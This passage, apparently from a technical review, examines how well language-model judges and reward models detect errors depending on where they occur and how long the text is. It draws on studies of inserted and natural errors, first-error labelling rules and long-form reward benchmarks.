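The original row shows how often a judge fails a correct solution, so it is the baseline for the other rows. Compared with that baseline, none of the three judges detected the wrong number in the middle. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning raised the failure rate by only 3 to 8 points, even though the cut left a visible break in the text.

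Errors at the very end seem much easier to catch, at least for the two larger judges, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. But the final answer is a special case, because a judge can check it by solving the problem or by comparing it with the reasoning above. Both judges rejected a wrong answer less often when it matched the reasoning than when it contradicted it, even though more of the solution was wrong, which suggests that they rely heavily on comparison. R1-distill, the small model that CoT-Pass@k originally used as its judge, rejected the wrong answer more often when it matched the reasoning.

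Researchers keep inserted errors away from the beginning and end because a judge can check the first step against the question and the last step against its own answer, without following anything in between. As a result, these tests can't compare errors at the beginning, middle and end. In the audit, moving the wrong number within the 40% to 70% range changed acceptance by at most 3 points. That is weak evidence against a position effect, because a judge that detects nothing will also show no effect of position.

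The median solution was 3,700 tokens long on the Portuguese school exams and 12,000 to 24,000 on the other four problem sets. Judges missed the wrong number in all five sets, so the longer solutions can't explain the failure.

The inserted error was also very small. Each wrong number was close to the original, for example with one digit changed or two digits swapped, and later steps still used the correct value. The researchers did not check by hand whether the solution depended on each number, so some may have been in side calculations that didn't affect it. A judge could reasonably treat such an error as a typo, although it was told to look for calculation errors even when the final answer was correct.

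### More serious errors, and false alarms

Judges do much better when a whole step is wrong. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used 450 mathematical solutions, with a median of 13 steps, in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step in each, between 30% and 90% of the way through, so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the step before.

In one experiment, the judge saw the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. GPT-4.1 detected 82.7% of the altered steps, o4-mini 92.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 94.7%. When the researchers showed them the original steps instead, the judges wrongly flagged 11.4%, 10.4% and 29.6% respectively. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate partly because it flagged steps more readily, including sound ones.

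In another experiment, each judge read the whole solution and had to name the first bad step. The judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the unaltered ones. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate leaves 54 points for o4-mini, down from 82 when it only had to assess one step. DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly identified the first bad step in 55.8% of the altered solutions, and o4-mini did so in 68.0%.

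False alarms could make judgements of single texts less reliable as the texts grow. Suppose a judge wrongly flags each sound step 4% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one step in a sound solution of *n* steps is:

1 − 0.96ⁿ

This gives 41% for 13 steps, close to o4-mini's rate of 40.4%, and 71% for 30 steps. The judge would reject a larger share of correct solutions as they got longer, even if it were equally accurate on every step. The judge's mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true increase may be smaller.

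Newer models still have trouble with flawed reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (*An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, 2026) inserted trivial flaws into mathematical solutions while keeping the answers valid. Frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, rated 17% to 48% of these solutions as flawless. When the researchers altered the models' internal representation of the final answer, the verdicts often flipped, which is direct evidence that a correct answer can make a judge overlook earlier errors. This effect would apply to errors at any depth. But if a test's only late errors were wrong answers, the effect would be easy to mistake for a weakness at detecting errors in the middle of a response.

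### Errors inserted into documents

Documents without a single final answer allow a fairer comparison between positions. In the benchmark of financial documents by He and colleagues, models generally did best near the end and worst in the middle. Seven of the nine models scored highest in the last third, and six scored lowest in the middle. The two exceptions to the first pattern were Qwen3-14B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Qwen3-14B, the strongest of the nine, scored 22.7% at the beginning, 13.1% in the middle and 20.6% at the end. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 1.6% at the beginning, 11.1% in the middle and 3.6% at the end.

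GPT-4o had the best overall score on the benchmark but is missing from the breakdown by position, so its results by position can't be compared with those in Huang and colleagues' matched insertion test. Some errors have no single position, because the researchers created contradictions between distant paragraphs, sometimes the first and the last. A model can only detect these by connecting the two paragraphs. Models did better when given a whole document than when given it in separate chunks, which the researchers attribute to such errors.

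The decline with length in this benchmark partly reflects differences between kinds of document. The best F1 score was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and under 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest. The inserted errors also differed, with research reports mostly receiving errors in dates, units and calculations, and contracts receiving conflicting clauses and incorrect legal references. Testing the effect of length alone would require inserting the same kinds of errors into longer and shorter versions of the same document.

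*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each inserted errors that undermined a paper's central claims. A fresh copy of the same model then searched the altered paper, and the researchers discarded every error it found in order to remove easy cases. The number of errors left in each section shows how often each model found its own errors there.

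| Location of the error | Found by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Found by GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods only | 51% of 1,273 | 56% of 541 |
| Experiments and results only | 34% of 469 | 39% of 257 |

Both models were 17 points worse at finding errors in the experiments and results, which usually come after the methods. In the financial documents, by contrast, late errors were easier to find. But the sections differ in more than position. A changed formula in the methods may contradict the equations around it, while a misleading interpretation of an experiment may fit its surroundings well. An earlier filter had also removed errors that the models predicted would be easy, including 81% of GPT-5's. Comparing sections therefore can't isolate the effect of position the way moving one error through the same text can.

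### Judging one text and comparing two

In most of these experiments, the judge evaluates one text on its own, while in a matched insertion test it picks the better of two nearly identical copies. A judge can do badly on the first task and well on the second. Suppose a judge scores texts from 0 to 10 but reports only whether they pass, which requires a score above 5, and deducts 0.3 for a false sentence. A text that would have scored 8.0 still passes at 7.7, and only texts between 5.0 and 5.3 change from pass to fail. The pass rate would barely move, yet the judge would rank every matched pair correctly if it could report its exact scores.

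Absolute judgements are also affected by factors that cancel out in a matched pair. Both copies in a pair contain an inserted passage at the same depth, so an interruption lowers both scores, and a judge's general strictness affects them equally. Tu, Ni and Bi's true statements allow a similar control, but only after the subtraction.

Pass rates can be converted into a rough pairwise accuracy. If the judge passes the sound copy and fails the flawed one, it ranks the pair correctly. If it gives both copies the same verdict, the pair is a tie and earns half a point. The accuracy is then:

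pairwise accuracy = 50% + (pass rate of sound copies − pass rate of flawed copies) / 2

Qwen3-8B's extra drops of 13.4 and 9.8 points correspond to accuracies of 56.7% at the start and 54.9% at the end. In the CoT-Pass@k audit, V4-Flash would score 87% on wrong final answers and 50% (chance) on wrong numbers in the middle. The judges would probably score higher in a direct comparison, because a pass or fail verdict hides any difference the judge detected that was too small to change the verdict.

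GPT-4o is the only judge in both Tu, Ni and Bi's experiment and the matched insertion test. With one false statement, its extra drop was similar whether the statement was at the start or the end. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o did better on errors near either end of a response than on errors in the middle. But Tu, Ni and Bi inserted nothing in the middle, so their results can't confirm that it does worse there.

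## Natural errors marked step by step

Inserting errors lets researchers control their depth, but inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes that language models make on their own. Xu and Gao (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026) measured the difference on logs of AI agents, where a judge had to name the turn at which the agent first went wrong. A simple classifier that saw only the words of one turn at a time found 65.7% of 108 inserted errors but only 20.0% of 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1, which read every turn so far, found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The wording of an inserted error can apparently reveal it, although part of the gap may come from the tasks, since every coding failure in the set was inserted.

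Studying natural errors requires someone to read each solution and mark where it goes wrong. Several benchmarks now have such labels, some for natural errors and some for inserted ones, and a few report accuracy by step. Their results conflict, since trained process reward models did better on later errors, while general language models were worse at choosing the next step at later steps. Natural errors are also harder to interpret because where a solution goes wrong depends on who solved the problem, how hard it was and how long the solution is.

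### Marking the first-error step

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed rules for marking the first error in a solution. The team collected 237 numbered solutions to 79 difficult physics questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first-error step is the earliest step containing a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. The step counts even if the solver later corrects the claim or the claim doesn't affect the answer. Skipping a derivation or dropping an approach after trying it is not an error, but a false claim made while trying the approach is.

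In one example, a problem states that a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution uses 2R. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final number. The first-error step is still step 2. Choosing the mistake that caused the wrong answer instead would require a second, less reliable judgement.

Even with these rules, annotators agree much more on whether there is an error than on where it is. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step and 64% of the time to within one step. For the main set, the researchers compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. When both labels marked a step, it was the same step 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance. The lead author then settled the disagreements without knowing where each label came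 from.

Labelling the steps after the first error is harder still. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, explain that later steps inherit the error, so their individual correctness is ill-defined. Take a shop with 12 boxes of 8 pens that sells 10 pens and then buys 3 packs of 5:

| Step | Arithmetic alone | Solution so far | Error propagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
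| 1. 12 × 8 = 86 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2. 86 − 10 = 76 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3. 3 × 5 = 15 | right | wrong | right |
| 4. 76 + 15 = 91 | right | wrong | wrong |

Step 2 is a valid subtraction but a false statement about the shop, so it could be labelled either correct or wrong. Jia and colleagues avoid this choice by labelling the whole solution up to each step, which stays wrong once it contains an error. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses error propagation to label the records of tool-using agents. Steps that depend on a mistake count as wrong until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

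The first error is at step 1 under all three rules, which is why benchmarks often score only the step with the first error. The labels for steps 2 to 4 differ between the rules, so a reward model's accuracy on later steps depends partly on which rule the annotators followed.

### Accuracy by step

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest sign that accuracy improves on later errors. Its errors are not natural, because GPT-4o introduced them by rewriting mathematical solutions that people had marked as fully correct. On average, across the benchmark's 6,216 problems, a solution has 13.4 steps and the first error comes at step 7.8. Process reward models, including Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B, were gradually more accurate on error steps that came later in the solution, while proprietary language models prompted to act as judges stayed about level.

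The two groups see different amounts of the solution when they score a step. A process reward model can't use later steps, so it can check an error at step 2 against only one earlier step, but an error at step 10 against nine. A prompted judge reads the whole solution before scoring any of it, so it can also compare an early error with later steps. This difference would explain both trends, though Song and colleagues didn't test it.

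The process reward models' improvement could have other explanations. The average solution contained 2.1 error steps, and a model that lowers its scores after a first error would get the later ones right without examining them. Accuracy on error steps also doesn't count false alarms. A model that flagged 10% of all steps at step 2 and 40% at step 10, regardless of correctness, would show the same upward trend. False alarms matter because these models strongly tend to approve steps. ReasonEval-7B was right on 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones.

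The kind of error also varies with position. Process reward models averaged 52.9 on circular reasoning, which first appeared at step 4.9 on average, and 64.2 on overconfident false statements, which first appeared at step 11.4 on average. The score combines performance on correct and wrong steps. The proprietary models also scored higher on overconfident statements (70.7) than on circular reasoning (62.0), but they showed no trend by step, so the mix of errors probably doesn't fully explain the trend in process reward models.

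Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a decline in one task but not in another. Their benchmark, *MPBench*, covers questions with images in science, mathematics and common sense, and GPT-4o again inserted the errors. They tested 12 general models as judges. In the step-judging task, each model read the question, the complete solution and the final answer, and scored every step. In the search task, it read the question and the steps so far, and chose between two candidate next steps.

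Performance on the search task generally fell as the error position increased. Step judging was less sensitive to position and sometimes improved at later steps. Xu and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate during a search or that the number of possible paths may grow too fast. The second suggestion fits the test poorly, because the model chose between only two candidates each time. Several of the 12 models were also close to guessing on the search task, where random choices would have an F1 score of 50. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 84.7, but five scored between 50 and 57, and two scored below 50.

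*ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an "early-step bias" in a process reward model for questions that require looking up documents. The model, which reads the question and the steps so far, was less accurate on early steps than on steps near the end. Sun and colleagues attribute this to greater randomness and uncertainty early on, and correct for it by simulating later steps before settling on a score.

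Accuracy means something different here, because the model is trained on labels from Monte Carlo simulation to predict whether most continuations from a step reach the right answer. That is hard to predict early, even for a step that contains no error. Suppose 60% of continuations from an early step would succeed and 95% from a late one, and the label is positive if more than half of eight sampled continuations succeed. The early step then gets a positive label only 59% of the time, and the late one more than 99.9% of the time. A model that estimated both probabilities exactly would still appear much less accurate on the early step.

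| Source and task | What the model reads | As errors or steps come later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues, process reward models | Steps so far | Better |
| Song and colleagues, prompted judges | Whole solution | About level |
| Xu and colleagues, step judging | Whole solution and answer | About level, sometimes better |
| Xu and colleagues, search | Steps so far and two candidates | Worse |
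| Sun and colleagues, process reward model | Steps so far | Better |

Accuracy stayed roughly level for models that read the whole solution, but rose or fell for those that read only part of it. Three papers are too few to establish this as a rule. A partial view can't by itself determine the direction, since trained process reward models improved and general models searching for a path got worse.

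### Missing an error and misplacing it

A judge can fail on a flawed solution by approving it or by blaming the wrong step. Yeadon and colleagues measured both failures by having eight language models judge the 237 solutions, 107 of which contained an error, first without the correct answer to the question and then with it.

| Result on flawed solutions | Without the answer | With the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
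| Named the right step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Named too early a step | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Named too late a step | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Missed the error | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Access to the correct answer more than halved the share of missed errors, but over half of that reduction came from flagging a step after the actual error. A wrong final answer shows that there is an error but not where it is. Only the last row of the table matters for a reward model that gives the whole response one score, because the model only has to lower the score, not locate the error. A process reward model that flags too late a step has approved the step where the reasoning failed.

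Uncertain labels make these results look worse than they are. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed, judges who weren't given the answer named the right step 38.2% of the time.

The researchers also showed the judges one step at a time, hiding everything after it. The judges then located 19.6% of errors exactly, down from 26.1%, and missed 42.2%, up from 38.3%. Seeing later text therefore seems to help, although this version also required a separate decision at every step, which gave the judges more chances to raise false alarms.

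In some tests, the judge is told that an error exists and only has to locate it. Xu and Gao gave judges 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, each with 30 steps and one inserted error. GPT-4.1 identified the right step in 58.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. GPT-4.1 chose a step after the error in 87 of its 128 wrong guesses (68%), and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 105 of 133 (79%). The median late guess was eight steps after the error.

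This looks like a tendency to blame later steps, but most of the available wrong steps were late. If the error is at step *k* of *n*, the share of the other steps that come after it is:

(n − k) / (n − 1)

The errors in these runs came at about step 9 on average, and 6,540 of the 9,019 other steps came after them, so random wrong guesses would fall after the error about 72.5% of the time. The standard error is about 4 points for each judge, so neither judge's result differs clearly from chance. The runs a judge got wrong may also have had a different mix of error positions from the full set.

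*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) gives stronger evidence of a real tendency. It tested six models on locating the first error in mathematical solutions known to be wrong, and compared whether they guessed too early or too late for each type of error. When a solution misunderstood the question, the models picked a step much later than the true one. When it left out a variable or added one, they tended to guess slightly too early. For calculation mistakes, they showed no tendency to guess early or late. A misreading can produce several steps that look sound on their own terms, which may explain why models detect it only once its consequences are visible.

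### First errors in agent records

A judge can label most steps correctly and still miss the first mistake. AgentProcessBench contains 1,000 records of agents using tools such as web search, in which experts labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. Each of the 20 models tested as judges reads the complete record and labels every step. The best, the reasoning version of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but its first-error accuracy was 65.8%. Without reasoning, it scored 78.3% and 55.0%, so reasoning helped much more with locating the first error than with labelling steps.

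Error propagation explains part of the gap between the two measures. If the first error in a 12-step record is at step 3 and is never corrected, steps 3 to 12 all count as wrong. A judge that flags only steps 5 to 12 gets 10 of the 12 steps right, or 83%, but fails to find the first error.

The 65.8% is also a share of all records, including those without errors, which count as successes if the judge flags nothing. It is therefore not the share of first errors found. For example, if 400 of the 1,000 records had no errors and the judge passed 360 of them, it would have found the first error in 298 of the other 600, or about half.

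The results differ by task. The table gives the scores of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning on the benchmark's four sets of tasks, along with average lengths calculated from Fan and colleagues' statistics.

| Tasks | Average steps | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 3.6 | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| GAIA (web research) | 6.5 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
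| BFCL (calling software functions) | 10.4 | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| τ²-Bench (long conversations with a user) | 14.2 | 83.4% | 63.6% |

As records get longer, step accuracy rises and first-error accuracy falls. First errors also tend to come later in τ²-Bench, whereas many in HotpotQA and GAIA occur at step 1, often because the agent calls a tool incorrectly. If the four sets were pooled, any difference between early and late errors could therefore come from the tasks, since badly formatted searches would be compared with misunderstandings of customers.

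### Why late errors differ from early ones

Length can create a trend by itself, since a 5-step solution can't have its first error at step 12. Imagine 100 flawed solutions of 5 steps and 150 of 15 steps, with first errors spread evenly over the steps. A judge finds 60% of the errors in the short solutions and 30% in the long ones, regardless of position. Each of steps 1 to 5 has 20 errors from short solutions and 10 from long ones, so the judge's accuracy there is:

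(20 × 60% + 10 × 30%) / 30 = 50%

Only long solutions reach steps 6 to 15, where the judge's accuracy is 30%. The 20-point drop comes entirely from the absence of short solutions at those steps. Measuring position as a fraction of solution length would remove the drop in this example, and the judge's accuracy would be 42% at every position.

Part of the difference between short and long solutions is luck. In Srivatsa and colleagues' two datasets, random guessing found the first error 18.3% of the time when solutions averaged 5.9 steps and 9.5% when they averaged 13.3. GPT-4o's accuracy was 54.5% and 39.3%. If a judge locates a share *d* of errors and guesses on the rest with success rate *c*, its accuracy *a* is d + (1 − d)c, and therefore:

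d = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Correcting for guessing gives GPT-4o 44% on the shorter solutions and 33% on the longer ones. Guessing accounts for about 4 points of the original 15-point gap. The rest could come from the difference in length or in the problems, which were school arithmetic in the first dataset and more advanced mathematics in the second.

Stronger solvers are another source of late errors, because a solution can only go wrong for the first time at step 12 if the first 11 steps are right. If a solver makes a mistake at each step with probability *q*, the probability that its first error is at step *k* is:

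q(1 − q)^(k − 1)

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of long solutions from a strong solver with a per-step error rate of q = 0.05 and a weak one with q = 0.2. The strong solver produces 23% of the first errors at step 2 but 62% of those at step 12. If its mistakes are subtler than the weak solver's, a judge will do worse on late errors even if an error's position doesn't affect how hard it is to detect.

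An early error also leaves more evidence for a judge that reads to the end. Suppose the judge has a 30% chance of spotting an error where it occurs, and each later step that depends on the error adds a 5% chance of noticing that something is wrong. In a 12-step solution, an error at step 2 affects ten later steps, and the judge detects it with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰, or 58%. An error at step 11 affects only one later step, and the probability is 34%. The judge recognises the faulty step 30% of the time in both cases, so the early error would be easier to detect but no easier to locate. The additional detections come from later steps, and the judge may well mark one of those as the error.

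Length, solver strength and visible damage would all tend to make late errors look harder to detect. They can't explain why process reward models did better on later errors in PRMBench. Solver strength plays no part there because GPT-4o inserted the errors, and the models couldn't see the damage that followed.

A judge's guessing habits can also distort the results. In Who&When Pro, a benchmark of failed agent runs that Xu and Gao audited, 52% of the errors from one agent system were at the last step. A judge that always blamed the last step would find all of those errors and no others, so it would seem much better at detecting late errors even if it never read the runs. Xu and Gao found a related problem in judges trained on the text-game runs, where the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the inserted error. These judges located at least 99.7% of the errors, but their accuracy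 fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps.

Natural errors are good evidence of how often judges miss or misplace the mistakes that models make, but much weaker evidence that position is the cause. A fairer comparison would use the same solver on problems of similar difficulty, match solutions by length, correct for guessing and report false alarms at each step. Even then, a later error has fewer steps after it, so the damage it does varies with its position. Huang and colleagues' matched pairs largely avoid this problem because Gemini wrote the surrounding text before anyone inserted the error, so nothing later in the response builds on it.

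## Accuracy on long responses and long inputs

Reward models score lower on most benchmarks of long text than on the original *RewardBench*, but length explains only part of the difference. Generative judges became less accurate as length increased in several tests, including GPT-4o in Huang and colleagues' matched insertion test, but not on every task. Sequence classifiers show little sign of a decline, although few studies have looked for one. Scores also depend on how close the responses are in quality, who labelled them, and how the benchmark scores cases where a judge gives no usable verdict.

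### Labels and scores on Long-form RewardBench

Long-form RewardBench, Huang and colleagues' main benchmark, has five tasks. The instructions come from existing datasets, such as Quora questions and logs of real chats, and more than 15 language models wrote the responses. In four tasks, the reward model picks the preferred response out of four. In the fifth, mathematical reasoning, it chooses between two, because it was hard to find three wrong solutions for every right one.

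| Task | Mean tokens, chosen | Mean tokens, rejected | Chosen longer by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | 44% |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | 55% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 33% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 33% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 5% |
| Overall | 3,208 | 2,741 | 17% |

Language models made the labels for every task except reasoning. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each instruction and scored the responses against them. The researchers picked one response at random as the chosen response and three with lower scores as the rejected responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the chosen response with each of the three, and the set stayed in the benchmark only if the chosen response clearly won all three comparisons. For reasoning, the researchers checked which solutions were correct.

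A high score on the other four tasks therefore means agreement with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, not necessarily with people. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, object that such labels can be circular, because they may contain the labelling models' biases. GPT-4o got no visible advantage from having helped to make the labels. When choosing among four responses, it agreed with them only 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the task. Either the labels are noisy, or GPT-4o judges quite differently when it scores responses against explicit criteria than when it chooses among them.

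The choice of responses may also make the benchmark easier. Many of the chosen responses came from large proprietary models, while most of the rejected ones came from smaller models, so a reward model could often be right only by recognising a stronger model's style. This could plausibly happen, since *One Bias After Another* found that reward models score responses higher or lower depending on how closely they resemble a particular language model's style.

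The table shows six of the leading reward models, with their scores on the two older benchmarks where Huang and colleagues give them.

| Reward model | Type | Long-form RewardBench | Its reasoning task | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Classifier | 74.9% | 78.7% | 74.9% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 74.6% | 78.4% | 72.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 74.4% | 80.1% | 76.5% | – |
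| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 74.4% | 72.3% | 76.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 73.6% | 90.2% | 77.2% | – |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 72.7% | 69.2% | 76.5% | 95.1% |

Sequence classifiers took 16 of the top 22 places, and one with only 3 billion parameters came first. Generative judges did better on mathematical reasoning, averaging 78% to the classifiers' 70%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the judges' ability to reason in writing before they decide.

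Across tasks, longer responses do not appear to be harder to judge. Almost all the models did worst on question answering, scoring between 46% and 61%, and did better on writing, where responses are about twice as long. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 classifiers are exceptions, scoring 86% and 88% on question answering but only 57% to 58% on answering from documents. Their scores on these two tasks may have been swapped, since switching them would bring both models' question-answering scores in line with the other models'.

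Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on 30,000 preference pairs split into four groups by length. The classifiers were about equally accurate regardless of which group they were trained on. The generative judges did better after training on longer responses, so part of their weakness may come from a lack of long training examples.

### How large is the gap to older benchmarks?

In Huang and colleagues' table, the 22 reward models average only 1.5 points lower on Long-form RewardBench than on *RewardBench 2*, and seven score higher on the long-form benchmark. This comparison gives little support to their conclusion that reward models do much worse on long responses than on ordinary ones.

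The 16 models with scores on both benchmarks average 89% on the original *RewardBench* and 69% on Long-form RewardBench. But chance accuracy is also lower on Long-form RewardBench, at about 32% compared with 50%, because it mixes choices among four responses with choices between two.

The Plackett-Luce conversion roughly estimates how much of the gap this explains. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 scored 60%, 78%, 78% and 82% on the four best-of-4 tasks, which correspond to about 82%, 91%, 92% and 93% on pairs. Including its 72% on reasoning and weighting the tasks by size gives an average of about 85%. This reduces the gap to its 90.2% on *RewardBench* from 16 points to 5, and the remaining gap comes mostly from mathematics.

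Length could reduce accuracy even when scores are similar, because the benchmarks contain different prompts and their rejected responses may differ in quality. A fair test would vary length while keeping the task and the difficulty of the comparison the same. Long-form RewardBench does this only in its insertion test.

### Long reasoning traces

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) report results by length. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 reasoning traces that models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote for problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 divided each trace into sections, 16 on average, and annotators with postgraduate degrees marked the sections that contained errors.

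Generative judges, which the paper calls critic models, read a whole trace and listed the faulty sections. Process reward models scored each section, and a score more than one standard deviation below the model's average counted as a reported error. The measure was the F1 score, calculated for each trace and then averaged.

The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8%. It found 57% of the faulty sections, and 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. GPT-4o scored 30.9%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 27.0%. The best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 29.2%. That score may understate its ability to rank sections, since it gave its lowest score to a faulty section in 49% of traces.

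The judges' scores were markedly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models' scores started lower but changed less. He, Li and colleagues suggest that process reward models are less affected by length because they assess sections one after another rather than the whole trace at once. But four of the six process reward models scored 12% or less overall, so their scores had little room to fall.

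False alarms accumulate in longer texts, which can lower F1 even when a judge is equally accurate on every section. For a single trace, F1 is:

F1 = 2 × errors found / (2 × errors found + false alarms + errors missed)

Suppose every trace has one faulty section, and at any length the judge finds it half the time and wrongly reports 10% of the sound sections. Its average F1 would be 44% on traces of 5 sections and 26% on traces of 25. The drop would be smaller if longer traces also contained more errors. Comparing detection and false-alarm rates at each length would show whether the judges really got worse.

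DeltaBench's scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested date from early 2025 or before. Later work has mostly used other tests. For example, *RefCritic* (2025) trained a judge that averaged 77 on ProcessBench, but this can't be compared with the 40.8% on DeltaBench because ProcessBench doesn't use long reasoning traces.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark is the closest test of newer judges, which must decide whether a long reasoning trace reaches the right answer. Without a reference answer, GPT-5.2 was right 71% of the time. Four other recent judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) were right 53% to 62% of the time, and their accuracy generally fell from the shortest quarter of the traces to the longest. The decline therefore isn't confined to older models. However, models tend to write more on harder problems, so the longest traces may be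 difficult to judge for reasons other than their length.

### Long inputs and unusable answers

*LongRM* introduced Long-RewardBench, which varies context length rather than response length. The judge reads a question, a context of up to 128,000 tokens and two or more responses, then picks the best response or ranks them. The labels come from automatic measures suited to each task, such as word overlap with a reference summary.

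In the first experiment in *LongRM*, four generative judges compared pairs of responses in two tasks, with 150 pairs for each range of context lengths. Below 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, the accuracy of all four fell below 50%, and it didn't recover consistently at greater lengths. The paper describes this performance as no better than random choice.

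A second set of results, over all the benchmark's pairwise tasks, looks quite different:

| Judge | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 27.4% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

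Nine of the 12 judges scored above 50% at 4,000 tokens, including three of the four from the first experiment, so it isn't safe to conclude that accuracy generally collapses at that length. The choice of tasks may explain the conflict with the first experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B had their highest scores at 128,000 tokens, probably because the longest pairs were easier in some other way.

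The scores far below 50% need a different explanation from poor judgement, because a judge that knew nothing could still guess. In the first experiment, Llama-3.3-70B got 0% on long-form reasoning at 128,000 tokens, which random choices would practically never produce. The likely cause is output that contains no usable verdict, which benchmarks usually count as wrong:

measured accuracy = (1 − share of invalid answers) × accuracy on valid answers

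A judge that is right 75% of the time when it answers, but gives an invalid answer 40% of the time, scores 0.6 × 75% = 45%. A judge that always answers and is right 45% of the time gets the same score. The first needs a fix to its output format or a longer context window, whereas the second needs better judgement.

*LongRM* reports that judges often did not follow the required format on long inputs, and that some wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts. Con-J-Qwen2-7B scored 0.8% on inputs four times as long as it was built for, and 73.9% after training on long inputs. Gemma-2-27B has a context window of only about 8,000 tokens, which probably explains its scores of zero.

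Unfamiliar task formats, like long inputs, can also lead to invalid answers. Huang and colleagues tested three judges fine-tuned mostly on pairs of responses. When the judges had to select the best of four responses, 8%, 23% and 69% of their answers were invalid. When they had to score responses, the shares were between 47% and 74%.

A sequence classifier avoids this problem because it always outputs a number. *LongRM* also tested two classifiers on the benchmark and found that they were already accurate and that training on long contexts improved them by only about 2 points. Some of the apparent advantage of classifiers on long inputs may therefore come from their output format.

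Newer judges do better. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each judge compared two records of how a language model had updated its notes during a long task. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 74.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 71.6%. Most judges stayed above 50% up to 64,000 tokens, even though the benchmark counted unreadable answers as wrong.

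Long contexts also seemed to make judges more likely to change their verdicts when the order of the candidates changed. When Tang and colleagues swapped the two records, only two of the judges they examined, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen2.5-72B, gave consistent verdicts on more than half the pairs at most of the lengths. The others became markedly inconsistent beyond 32,000 tokens.

### Benchmarks with expert labels

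Chen and colleagues' LongJudgeBench combines six datasets in which experts, not language models, scored, ranked or compared long texts, or verified their answers. The texts average 9,250 tokens, about three times the length of those in Long-form RewardBench. Each judge received a plain prompt, a list of criteria, reference material, or both the criteria and the reference material.

The best result was 67.4%, from Qwen3-Max with reference material. The mean over all 32 combinations of judge and setting was 56.4%, and the mean with a plain prompt was 53.3%. Chance level isn't 50% for every dataset, so a figure near 50% doesn't necessarily mean a judge was close to guessing. A judge's scores often imply a tie where the experts had a preference, and the benchmark counts these ties as errors, along with refusals and inputs that exceed a judge's limit.

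For four of the stronger judges, Chen and colleagues sorted each dataset by length and divided it into quarters. They used the plain prompt, which keeps the input shorter, so overflow is less likely to explain the results.

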